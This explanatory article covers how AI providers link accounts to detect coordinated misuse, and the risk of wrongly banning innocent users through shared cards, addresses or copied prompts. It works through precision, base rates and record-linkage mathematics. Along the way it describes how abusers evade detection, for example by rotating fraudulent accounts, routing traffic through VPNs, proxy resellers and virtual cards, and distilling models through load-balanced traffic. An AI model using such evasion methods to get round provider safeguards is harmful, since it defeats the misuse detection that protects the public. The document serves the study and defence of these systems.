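# Guilt by association in linking accounts to detect coordinated misuse of AI services

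## What is account linking, and when is it guilt by association?

Account linking means grouping accounts on an online service by features they share, such as a payment card, a network address or a habit of phrasing, to work out who is behind them. Providers, the companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) models to users through an app or a programming interface, use it to find misuse that one person or group has spread over many accounts. A link is a recorded feature that accounts share, and a cluster is a set of accounts that a provider treats as belonging together because of their links. Account linking catches people whom a review of single accounts would miss, but it can also lead a provider to punish someone for what a stranger did.

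For example, one person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The person rotated through the accounts to get around usage limits and detection, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A program named "fake_news_3.py" sent Claude fixed batches of requests: 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories promoted the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, and smeared its opponents. The person wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and meant the stories for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy.

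Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, the output of 100 runs of the program. If the actor split the work evenly, each account made three or four of those runs. A reviewer who opened one account might well have recognised fake news and closed the account. But its conversations might not have pointed to the other 28, and the actor could have carried on after losing about 3% of its capacity.

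Sometimes a reviewer who looked at accounts one at a time would find nothing to object to. In September 2024 a tool that groups similar conversations led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which introduces the tool, explains that no individual conversation broke the company's rules; the violation lay in the pattern across accounts. The accompanying research paper, *Clio* (2024), adds that the network was abusing the free version of Claude. Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, can look just as innocent in a single prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reproduces a prompt that reads like any request for data analysis and was recognizable as part of an attack only when variants arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

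Providers therefore use automatic classifiers to score individual requests and replies, and have investigators look for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic describes its investigations as a safety net for harms that the automatic checks miss.

### Accounts, organisations, keys and bans

An account is a record that lets someone use a provider's models. It usually includes an email address or phone number and, if the user pays, a card. Someone who chats with a model in a browser signs in to an account. A programmer who wants software to call the model also needs an API (application programming interface) key, a secret string that the software sends with every request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who has the key can use it. Anthropic found that in one series of break-ins, criminals used a victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.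 In the billing records, those attacks would have looked like the victim's own work.

Business customers usually get access through an organisation, which on these services means a set of members and keys under one bill. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Admin API* describes how an administrator manages the members and keys, and how the holder of an individual account can also set up an organisation. The administrator can open workspaces for separate teams or projects, while billing stays central. An organisation can therefore be anything from one person with a script to a large company. A dating-app fraud that Anthropic broke up in 2026 used many throwaway organisations.

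A proxy reseller sells access to a provider's model through accounts it controls. Its customers may live in a country the provider does not serve, or may just want a discount. Anthropic reports that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

A ban can close a single account or, at the organisation level, remove access for every member of a company or team. Anthropic banned the accounts of the Bangladeshi operation, and in several other cases in the same report it banned an organisation along with the account. It also expected the actor in Gaibandha to return under new accounts, and built detectors for the operation's habits. With this kind of linking, a new account can fall under suspicion because its user works the way a banned user did.

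### What "linked" can mean

Strictly speaking, "linked" means only that two accounts share a recorded feature. But people who use the word usually mean one of four larger claims, which differ greatly in how much blame they pass from one account to the other.

The most serious link is that both accounts have the same controller, meaning the person or organisation that directs what an account does, whoever's name it is in. If a trader owns two market stalls under different names and sells stolen phones at one, the market can hold the trader to account at both, because the blame belongs to the trader. In the same way, blame for what one account did applies fully to the controller's other accounts. Once Anthropic had established that a single actor directed all 29 accounts, it no longer mattered which of them had produced which headline. But the blame belongs to whoever controls the account,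 who may not be the customer billed for it. If thieves steal a company's API key and use it for attacks, the company is a victim, even though its account paid for them.

Using the same service is a much weaker connection. If two people rent boxes at the same mailbox shop and one turns out to be running a fraud, the other is not to blame for it. A virtual private network (VPN) can put a great many strangers in the same position, because it sends its customers' internet traffic out through shared addresses. Such an address is a hub, a shared feature that joins very many unrelated accounts. A customer may be at fault for using a service that the provider's terms forbid, but that is a separate and often lesser fault.

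Proxy resellers blur the distinction, because the reseller controls every account in its pool while the people using those accounts have nothing to do with each other. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The reseller is responsible for running the relay, but only one customer is responsible for the application. Some people in such pools don't know they are in one. The Chinese developer Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while those customers believed they were using Moonshot's model.

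Other accounts are linked only by similar behavior, which is weaker evidence of a common controller than it looks, because people copy. Two job applicants who send the same cover letter may have found the same template online, and neither is responsible for a lie the other added. Hackers copy too. Anthropic's report describes unconnected hacking operations, several of which relied on publicly available attack software or derivatives of it. An investigator who looked only at methods could have mistaken them for one group.

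OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, had to judge a likeness of this sort between Chinese influence operations, which are efforts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them or that they are coordinated. An account on the social network X that belonged to one operation had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from another had already shared. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the overlap was "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", although it strengthened the impression of one. That assessment seems right. A likeness is a reason to examine the second account, and if its user is also spreading fabrications, that conduct is blameworthy whether or not the people behind the two accounts have ever met. Shared aims don't prove a connection either. The output from Gaibandha was uniformly favourable to the Awami League, but Anthropic found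 no proof that the party had directed or paid for it.

Linked accounts can also belong to different members of the same organisation. If a charity's bookkeeper embezzles, the volunteers who share the same office, letterhead and bank account are not guilty of theft. Members of an organisation that uses an AI service share a bill by design, and people in one office often share a network address too, so honest colleagues' accounts show the same links that suggest a single controller. A member's share of the blame depends on what they knew and directed, so a manager who ordered the abuse is partly to blame, but someone in another department who had never heard of it is not.

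Even people who work directly on an operation's projects may not know its purpose. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a research centre that Russian operatives appeared to control through an invented identity. The centre recruited people in Latin America to do its research, and OpenAI concluded from the available evidence that they did not know whom they were working for and acted in good faith. An operation may also claim members it does not have. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that researchers whom another think tank presented as its own say the affiliation was false.

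In account linking, guilt by association means treating a shared service, similar behaviour or a shared organisation as proof that the same person controls both accounts. Even if the data is accurate and both accounts did use the same address, template or company card, different people may have been using them. A provider makes this mistake when it judges an account on the link alone. Opening an investigation because of a link is not guilt by association, and neither is banning an abuser's colleague for the colleague's own conduct.

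### Precision, recall and base rate

How many people a provider wrongly accuses depends on how good its test is and how rare abuse is among the accounts it tests. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them are abusive. The base rate, which is the share of accounts that are abusive before anyone considers any evidence, is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The provider runs a test that catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

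The test flags 99 of the 100 abusive accounts, so its recall, the share of abusive accounts that it flags, is 99%. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is 9,999. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is therefore 99 out of 10,098, or about 1%. A provider that banned every flagged account would remove 101 innocent customers for every abuser.

Anthropic wrote in its 2024 post on Clio that its classifiers had sometimes flagged harmless users, such as job seekers who wanted advice on their own résumés and *Dungeons & Dragons* players who were discussing combat statistics. At that time, Anthropic did not let Clio's outputs trigger automatic enforcement.

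In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of innocent accounts that the test wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. In the example, raising recall from 99% to 100% would add one correct flag. Reducing the share of innocent accounts flagged from 1% to 0.01% would spare about 9,900 people and raise precision to about one half.

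Linking appeals to providers because it can raise *b*. Suppose a provider applies the same test only to 200 accounts that share some feature with a seed account, which it has already judged abusive, and that half of the 200 are abusive too. The test then flags 99 abusers and one innocent customer, for a precision of 99%. But this precision depends on how many of the linked accounts are abusive. If the shared feature is the address of a popular VPN, the base rate among the 200 may be hardly higher than in the whole population, and the test will flag about two innocent people and probably no abusers.

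High recall may not stop an actor who controls many accounts. Had Anthropic found 28 of the 29 accounts in Bangladesh, its recall for that operation would have been 97%, but the actor would still have had a working account. A provider that wants to find the last account is tempted to act on weaker links, which bring in more people who share only a service, a habit or an employer with the actor.

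## Which signals connect one account to another?

A provider cannot see who is typing, so it looks for traces that one controller would leave on several accounts. Linking accounts helps it enforce bans, and also supports safeguards that add up a user's requests over many sessions to catch someone who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that such safeguards rely on a stable identifier, such as an account, and that a determined abuser could rotate between accounts to get round them. However, each new account takes effort and perhaps another card or phone number, and the switching itself can look odd.

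### Payment, addresses and sign-up details

When a customer adds a card, the provider or its payment processor can store a code that stands for the card number. If two accounts have the same code, the same card paid for both. Usually one person is paying for others, such as a parent for a family or an employer for a team. Sometimes the card was stolen. Anthropic reports that proxy resellers open accounts with stolen cards, and if the cardholder is also a customer, the code links the victim's account to the thieves' accounts. Accounts with different cards can still be connected, because virtual cards let one person pay under many numbers. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used virtual cards in a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts.

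Every request also comes from an internet protocol (IP) address, which the provider needs to send back the answer. Two accounts that keep using the same address may belong to one person, or to two people who share a house, office or university. Mobile phone companies also often put many customers behind a single address, and VPNs add to the number of people who may share one. Both operations in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reached ChatGPT through VPNs, because OpenAI does not allow access from China. A student in Shanghai who wanted help with an essay would have to do the same. Some proxy services route traffic through ordinary home connections, so the address on an abusive account can belong to a household that knows nothing about the abuse.

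An address that leads to a rented server can be more informative, since fewer people have a reason to use it. Anthropic found that the people behind the dating-app fraud sent their requests through one proxy server in the United States. In another case, about 70 fabricated news sites, many of them carrying articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, shared a deployment identifier that linked the whole network to one account. A legitimate web agency that builds and hosts sites for dozens of clients can also leave the same identifier on all of them.

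At sign-up, the provider collects an email address and often a phone number. It can also record the device's browser, operating system and language, or store a cookie to recognise the device later. Different people can look like one user if they share a laptop, use the same school computer room or work on identically configured office machines. An email address is harder to share by accident. When OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing messages, at least one had registered with an address reportedly used to send such messages. Other sign-up details, such as a foreign phone number, can look suspicious without indicating misuse. The users behind three Iranian propaganda operations registered with foreign numbers because Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but emigrants who keep their old numbers also have foreign ones.

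### Timing and request metadata

Providers log when each request arrives, and accounts that start and stop together, or take turns, may be following one schedule. OpenAI saw this in a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Korean and worked on malware. Many of the accounts were active in the same narrow windows, and each stuck to one job, such as converting browser extensions or configuring a VPN server. Comparing their prompts might not have revealed the connection, because the accounts were doing different things. But an honest software team that keeps office hours and divides up its work would show the same pattern. OpenAI also found overlaps with a security firm's research on attacks against South Korean diplomats, though it still declined to say who was behind the accounts.

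Hours of activity are an even weaker signal when they only suggest a time zone. One set of accounts in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) was active mostly during business hours in mainland China, which are also business hours in Singapore, Manila and Perth.

Request metadata is information that accompanies a prompt but isn't part of it, such as the name and version of the software that sent it. AI coding programs, often called agents or harnesses, can leave recognisable text in every request. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek checked incoming requests for such text to identify customers who used certain coding programs, and secretly passed some of their requests to Claude.

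Metadata can make unrelated accounts look alike because many people run the same software. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services, usually against the services' terms. They found 1,828 code changes that each appeared in more than one project, across 90 projects in total. The ten most popular projects had 89% of all the stars users had given. Thousands of strangers could therefore send requests with the same structure, and break the same rule, without any one person or group controlling their accounts.

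Account switching can also be built into the software. Of the 1,588 routes to a model that Hou and colleagues traced, 304 (19.1%) included a way to select or rotate accounts. Not all services prohibit having several accounts. Of 62 services with published terms, 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims on free allowances, and 48 restricted account sharing.

### Three distillation campaigns

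In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 700 each, which a programmer using a coding agent could reach in ordinary work.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges, but Anthropic gave the most detail about how its accounts were connected. Anthropic observed synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods, which it took as signs of load balancing, in which a program spreads work over several accounts so that none becomes overloaded or conspicuous. Each sign has an innocent explanation on its own. A company card could explain the shared payment methods, and a popular scheduling program could explain the synchronised traffic. It is harder to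 explain why separate customers would share payment methods and also send traffic in sync.

The accounts in the Moonshot campaign, which involved over 3.4 million exchanges, had less in common. The company used hundreds of accounts, of several types and through several routes, and Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified the campaign from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It did not say which fields matched. A work email address would be strong evidence, whereas a developer's name might come from a configuration file that someone else had copied.

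MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed the campaign through metadata and infrastructure, then checked its timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also switch to a new model on its first day, and rival developers often work on similar products at the same time, so timing alone would have been a poor basis for an accusation. It was useful here because it agreed with the other evidence.

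Shared payment cards and synchronised requests help to show that accounts belong together, while staff profiles and roadmaps help to show who is using them. All three developers reached Claude through proxy services, so a shared card might identify the reseller who bought the accounts, while the metadata might identify a customer who rented them. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. None of the three companies had publicly responded to the accusations when the news site TechInformed reported them.

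### Prompts and published text

The sample prompt that Anthropic published with these accusations begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and continues with a request for insights supported by complete and transparent reasoning. Guides to prompting commonly recommend giving the model a role and asking it to explain itself, so the prompt is not suspicious in itself. Sending it often would not be suspicious either, since a firm that sells automated sales reports might send those instructions thousands of times a day, each time with a different customer's figures.

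But such a firm would rarely spread its work over hundreds of accounts that all target the same narrow capability, as the distillers did. The request for full reasoning also makes more sense as part of distillation, because written-out reasoning is valuable for training another model.

An honest application can also send the same template from hundreds of unrelated accounts if it asks users to supply their own API keys. A provider that compared only templates would confuse this with distillation. The text after the template should differ, since real users ask about whatever concerns them, while a distiller needs many examples of the same skill.

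Investigators can also search the open internet for an account's output. Two accounts may be working together if their text appears on the same page. OpenAI used this approach on an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its users were probably in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay, Argentina and Kazakhstan, and some prompted in English and others mainly in Russian. Addresses and language would have correctly suggested separate people, but comments from different ChatGPT accounts appeared under the same posts, and one Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate instructions that seemed to be meant for a colleague in Pakistan.

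The value of a match between text in an account and a published article depends on which came first. Someone who pastes a news article into ChatGPT for translation will have matching text in their account even though they had no part in writing it. In the Rudnev case, a user edited an article on 26 October 2025 and it appeared online the next day, which rules out that explanation.

It can also be unclear how text got from an AI account to the social media accounts that posted it. A user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in one prompt, and six different X accounts posted six of them. Coincidence can't plausibly explain this, but OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets reached those accounts, which sometimes posted material that ChatGPT had not written. The ChatGPT user may have controlled the accounts, or supplied or sold the tweets to whoever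 did.

### How providers compare millions of prompts

Software can easily find identical prompts, but an exact comparison fails if even one word changes. Older methods for social media looked for accounts that posted the same links or hashtags at nearly the same time. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence operations, warns that language models remove much of this overlap without extra effort, because every message can be a new paraphrase or translation.

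Text embeddings get round some of the rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of how close two lists *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of *a*. If two texts had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it would be 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

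Comparing every prompt with every other would take too long, so a program can sort them into groups. In k-means, an analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the embeddings. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. This puts every prompt in a group, even if it fits none of them well.

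Clio, a tool Anthropic used to find the spam network in 2024, was an early public example of this approach. A model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then computes embeddings of the summaries, groups them with k-means, and has a model write a title and description for each group. The paper *Clio* reports a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the tool recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This result shows how well Clio can identify what people are talking about, but the test did not measure how well it can tell whether two accounts have the same controller.

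Clio hides individuals in ordinary use. It discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a model grades each description for privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the grading scale as 1 to 5. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops both the account minimum and the privacy grading, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Staff found some accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and many others that used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play.

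In the role-play case, the removals depended on the link between the accounts. Anthropic prohibits such content but generally does not remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because it had concluded that they were coordinated. People share elaborate role-play prompts, so someone who had copied one from a forum could have looked much like a member of the network. Anthropic's staff investigated the accounts before removing them.

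Newer systems combine text with other signals. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes FraudSquad, which looks for accounts that both post at the same times and use similar machine-written language. It improved precision by 44% over the best earlier methods. However, it was designed to detect spam reviews, which are short and public, so an AI service would have to test the method on its own accounts before relying on that figure.

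### Matching authors by what they write

A more ambitious method tries to identify the person who wrote the text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can do this. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and removed the names and links from the forum accounts. The models then had to find each profile's owner among about 89,000 forum users.

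A model summarised what each user had revealed. Embeddings picked out the 100 closest candidates, a second model selected the best match or none, and a third checked the choice and gave a confidence level. When the researchers accepted only the most confident answers, the system reached 99% precision and found 45.1% of the people. At the same precision, embeddings alone found 4.4%, and an older technique that compared listed facts such as employers and cities found 0.1%. At 90% precision, the full system found 54.2% and embeddings alone 26.3%.

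Results depended heavily on how much people had written about themselves. When the researchers tried to match the same users across Reddit's film forums using only their opinions of films, recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. Among users who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places, recall at 90% precision was 48.1%. In a third experiment, they split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart, and the system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

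The researchers also found that embedding similarity was a poor guide to confidence. Pairs with very high scores often belonged to different people, so a similarity of 0.96 shouldn't be read as a 96% chance of a common controller.

In the main experiments by Lermen and colleagues, every profile had a true match, but most accounts on an AI service probably don't. The researchers estimated that if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system could maintain 90% precision only by proposing so few matches that recall fell to about 9%.

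The method relies on what people say. Traditional authorship research instead looks at how they say it, such as how often they use small words like "of" and "but", and tries to keep the topic from influencing the result. The difference matters for linking accounts because two engineers at one company might describe the same product, city and deadline, and a system that matches content could mistake them for one person. Writing style might distinguish them, but if an agent writes most of their prompts, little personal style may be left.

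None of these experiments used the logs of an AI service. The closest one used interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists about their work. Out of 33 interviews, the system identified 9 people correctly and 2 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. So some people can be identified from their conversations with an AI, but it is unknown how often a provider could safely link two accounts this way.

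### What providers keep to themselves

Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise distillation, and tools to detect coordination across large numbers of accounts. It does not say what goes into a fingerprint, how much weight a shared card carries compared with a shared address, or what score leads to a ban. Its February post also gives no figure for accounts it linked by mistake. OpenAI says it judges ambiguous requests by patterns of behaviour instead of single exchanges. That principle is sensible, but customers can't tell from it how much of a pattern is enough.

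The February post gives no reason for leaving out the weights and thresholds. The most likely reason is that abusers would use them to avoid detection. OpenAI has seen a similar case, in which a scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after months of online discussion about them as a sign of AI writing.

Providers share some details with each other. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and publishes some of them. In the dating-app case, it published only infrastructure that it believed the operators controlled and judged useful to others, and it gave details about the app stores directly to Apple and Google. Leaving out shared infrastructure protects the outsiders who also use it, because other companies may block anything that is published.

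## How much does a shared card, address or prompt prove?

A shared feature is evidence of a common controller only if accounts with the same controller share it more often than accounts with different controllers. Statisticians developed a way to measure this difference to work out whether two records, such as a marriage certificate and a birth certificate, concerned the same person. Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* gave the method its standard form in 1969. The British government still uses it to match people's records across courts, prisons and probation, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*.

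### The Fellegi–Sunter model

For each feature, the model uses the probability *m* that two accounts with the same controller share it, and the probability *u* that two accounts with different controllers do. The likelihood ratio, *m*/*u*, is how many times more likely two accounts are to share the feature if they have the same controller than if they don't.

To turn this ratio into a probability, an investigator also needs a starting point. Let *p* be the probability that two accounts have the same controller before anyone compares the feature. Among all pairs of accounts, a fraction *pm* have the same controller and share the feature, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*u* have different controllers but share it anyway. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the odds of a common controller after a match:

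posterior odds = *pm* / ((1 − *p*)*u*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*m* / *u*).

The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. An online tutorial, *m and u values* (2023), gives a simple example. Two records of the same person almost always agree on month of birth, and two strangers' records agree about one time in 12, so the ratio is about 12. If the odds that two records belong to the same person were 1 to 120, a matching month raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

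The tutorial describes *u* as a measure of coincidence and *m* mainly as a measure of data quality, since one person's records usually differ because of typing errors or a change of address. On an AI service, *m* also depends on how hard the person controlling the accounts tries to make them look unrelated, so a provider's estimate of *m* can become outdated as soon as abusers change their habits.

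### Two cards and an address

In an example with invented numbers, a provider has 10 million accounts and has banned one, the seed account, for running an influence operation. Whoever controls the seed account also controls 29 others, its siblings, which makes the operation about as large as the one in Gaibandha. The remaining 9,999,970 accounts belong to strangers who had no part in it. The odds that an account picked at random is a sibling are 29 to 9,999,970, or about 1 to 345,000.

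Suppose the seed account's user paid with a private card that also pays for 30% of the siblings, or 8.7 accounts on average. The card usually pays for no innocent accounts, but occasionally it pays for one, such as a husband's or a flatmate's, so the average is 0.2. Here *m* is 0.3 and *u* is about one in 50 million, which gives a likelihood ratio of 15 million. Multiplying by the starting odds gives 43.5 to 1, so a matching account is a sibling 98% of the time. Counting gives the same answer, since 8.7 of the 8.9 matching accounts are siblings.

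| Feature shared with the seed account | Matching siblings | Matching strangers | Likelihood ratio | Matches that are siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private card | 8.7 | 0.2 | 15 million | 98% |
| Proxy reseller's card | 8.7 | 200 | 15,000 | 4% |
| Mobile carrier's shared address | 14.5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.4% |

Now suppose the person behind the operation rents accounts from a proxy reseller, whose card pays for 8.7 of the siblings and for accounts used by 200 strangers. Only 4% of the matches are siblings, but the same card would be excellent evidence if the provider just wanted to find the reseller's accounts.

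The mobile carrier's address matches more of the siblings than either card does, but it also matches 1,000 strangers. Its likelihood ratio of 5,000 would be overwhelming evidence if the provider had only two suspects. But there were 345,000 strangers for each sibling to begin with, so the matching accounts still include 69 strangers for each sibling. Banning everyone at that address would remove 1,000 innocent customers and leave half of the siblings in place.

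A shared card or address therefore has no fixed weight as evidence. Fellegi and Sunter made this point about surnames, where agreement on a rare name counts for more than agreement on a common one. A provider can apply the same idea by counting how many accounts use each card or address. These counts are likely to be very uneven, and for addresses they also vary by region.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had this problem with WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. To treat each network address as one user, they first removed addresses that looked shared, such as those with conversations from more than three countries or in more than three languages. The 3,099 addresses they removed were fewer than 0.2% of the total but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. They warned that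 even after this filtering, an address was a much less reliable sign of a single user than the logins and cookies they had for another service.

The 98% for the private card also depends on how many siblings there are, which the provider doesn't know when it starts looking. If the card and its likelihood ratio stayed the same but the controller had only one other account, the card would match 0.3 siblings and 0.2 strangers on average, and a match would be right 60% of the time. If the controller had no other accounts, every match would be wrong.

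A mismatch proves little in this example. Since 70% of the siblings do not share the private card, a different card on an account reduces the odds that it is a sibling by only 30%. A mismatch can be much stronger evidence when people aren't hiding. In the tutorial's figures, records that disagree on gender are 25 times less likely to belong to the same person.

### Thresholds and error rates

Fellegi and Sunter turned the likelihood ratio into a rule with three outcomes. A pair of records is a link if its ratio is above an upper threshold, a non-link if it is below a lower threshold, and a possible link, which a person has to check, if it is in between. They proved that, for given rates of false links and false non-links, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided.

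The error rates in this theorem are the share of unrelated pairs that the rule links and the share of true matches that it rejects, not the share of links that are wrong. A rule that linked the seed to every account on the carrier's address would link only one stranger in 10,000, yet 98.6% of its links would be wrong. Fellegi and Sunter pointed out that their theorem doesn't use prior probabilities, which would matter to someone who wanted to minimise the total number of mistakes. A provider that is about to ban people should know what share of its links are wrong, and it needs the prior to work that out.

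Binette and Steorts (2022), in their review *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, report that real linkage projects tend not to achieve their stated error rates, because the models rest on simplifying assumptions and uncertain estimates. When statisticians matched the 1990 US census against a follow-up survey, they set the thresholds by looking through lists of candidate pairs.

A provider would find *m* harder to estimate than *u*. It can get a rough value of *u* by counting, but to measure *m* it needs groups of accounts known to have one controller. The groups it knows about are mostly ones it has caught, often because they shared a card or an address, so its records would make such sharing look more common among abusers than it is. Insurers also lack enough reliable examples. Campo and Antonio (2024), in *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data*, explain that investigations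 are so slow and expensive that only a few claims are ever labelled fraudulent or honest. The Ministry of Justice has staff label samples of record pairs by hand, but does not treat their labels as certain, because a person can't be sure whether two records match.

### Why signals cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for a shared card and a shared address assumes that the two are unrelated among strangers. In the invented example, half of the siblings that share the private card would also share the carrier's address, which makes 4.35 accounts. Under that assumption, the expected number of innocent accounts with both would be 0.2 × 1/10,000, or 0.00002. The odds would rise from 43.5 to 1 to 217,500 to 1, and an investigator might feel justified in banning the account without looking at it.

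But the innocent people who share a card with the seed account's user are often family or flatmates. Suppose half of them live with that user and connect through the same address. Then 0.1 innocent accounts share both features on average, and the odds are 4.35 to 0.1, or 43.5 to 1. These are the same odds as for the card alone, so the address adds no evidence, and multiplication would overstate the odds 5,000 times.

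The second ratio should compare siblings and strangers *among the accounts that already share the card*. Half of each group share the address, so the ratio is 1. If all the innocent card-sharers lived at the address, the ratio would fall below 1. A match on the address would then lower the odds to about 22 to 1, and an account with the same card and a different address would be more suspicious than one with the same address.

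The links between honest colleagues' accounts depend on each other in the same way, so a provider that multiplied the ratios for a company card, an office network and regular working hours would count one shared employer three times.

Fellegi and Sunter assumed that agreements on different features were independent among matching pairs of records, and also among non-matching pairs. In their example, two strangers with the same name are no more likely than other strangers to have the same address. They warned that if this assumption was false, the weights might no longer be interpretable as probabilities. But they believed the links would still be reliable if the files contained enough identifying information.

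In *Ignoring Dependency between Linking Variables*, Tromp, Méray and colleagues (2008) tested how much harm it does to assume that the features used to link records are independent. They matched Dutch midwives' records of pregnancies to obstetricians' records using nine features, including the baby's expected and actual dates of birth. These dates are closely related, so two different babies that share one are more likely than other pairs to share the other. Multiplying the separate probabilities gave a 0.000007 chance that both dates would agree for different babies. The measured chance was 0.000073, about ten times higher.

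With all nine features, correcting the mistaken assumption of independence changed only 58 pairs out of nearly 66,000 links, which supports Fellegi and Sunter's optimism. But with five features, the method that assumed independence estimated 1,251,752 matches, several times the number of pregnancies in either file. It gave so much weight to agreement on the two dates that it counted disagreement on everything else as clerical error.

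Tromp and colleagues then simulated two files of 40,000 records with 7,000 true matches, so they could count the mistakes. Assuming independence produced 106,009 false links on average and missed 20 true matches. Nearly half of those false links were between records that agreed only on the two dates. The correction reduced the false links to 51 but raised the missed matches to 68.

They corrected this by treating the two dates as one signal with four possible results: both agree, only the first agrees, only the second agrees, or neither does. Each result gets its own *m* and *u*. A provider could do the same for cards and addresses by counting how often unrelated accounts share both. But the number of combinations grows very quickly as the provider adds signals, and some will be too rare to measure. In those cases, it would be safer to count only the stronger signal than to multiply the two.

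### Copied prompts and shared mistakes

The same test works for prompts. Suppose all 29 siblings use a template that their controller copied from a public repository, and 5,000 strangers have copied it too. A match would correctly identify a sibling only 0.6% of the time, even though every sibling matches and the text is identical. If the controller had instead written a private prompt with unusual errors, and an average of only 0.5 strangers had the same text, a match would be correct 98% of the time. Such a stranger might be a contractor who reused the prompt for another client.

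Exact copies of prompts are common in public code. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 85,209 prompts from software on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 8,169 groups of duplicates. Most groups had only two members, but one prompt appeared 580 times. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, looked at collections of prompts that people had put together for others to use. Of the 24,800 prompts, 10.1% were exact duplicates.

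People also paste popular templates into chatbots. In WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found 145,547 conversations that began with the same request to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Templates whose first 500 characters appeared in at least 100 conversations made up 39% of the collection. Most of the top templates arrived in intense bursts, which suggests automated use, but the Midjourney template did not. A burst of identical prompts may therefore be better evidence that accounts share a controller than the same number spread over years, though a newly popular template could also cause a burst.

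Two accounts that share an odd mistake may belong to different people who copied the same text. Investigators may still pay special attention to such mistakes, since two people are unlikely to make the same one independently. Basmov and colleagues found one prompt 580 times, and it contains a quotation that opens with a single quotation mark and closes with a double one. Anyone who had seen this error in only two accounts might have taken it for one careless writer's habit.

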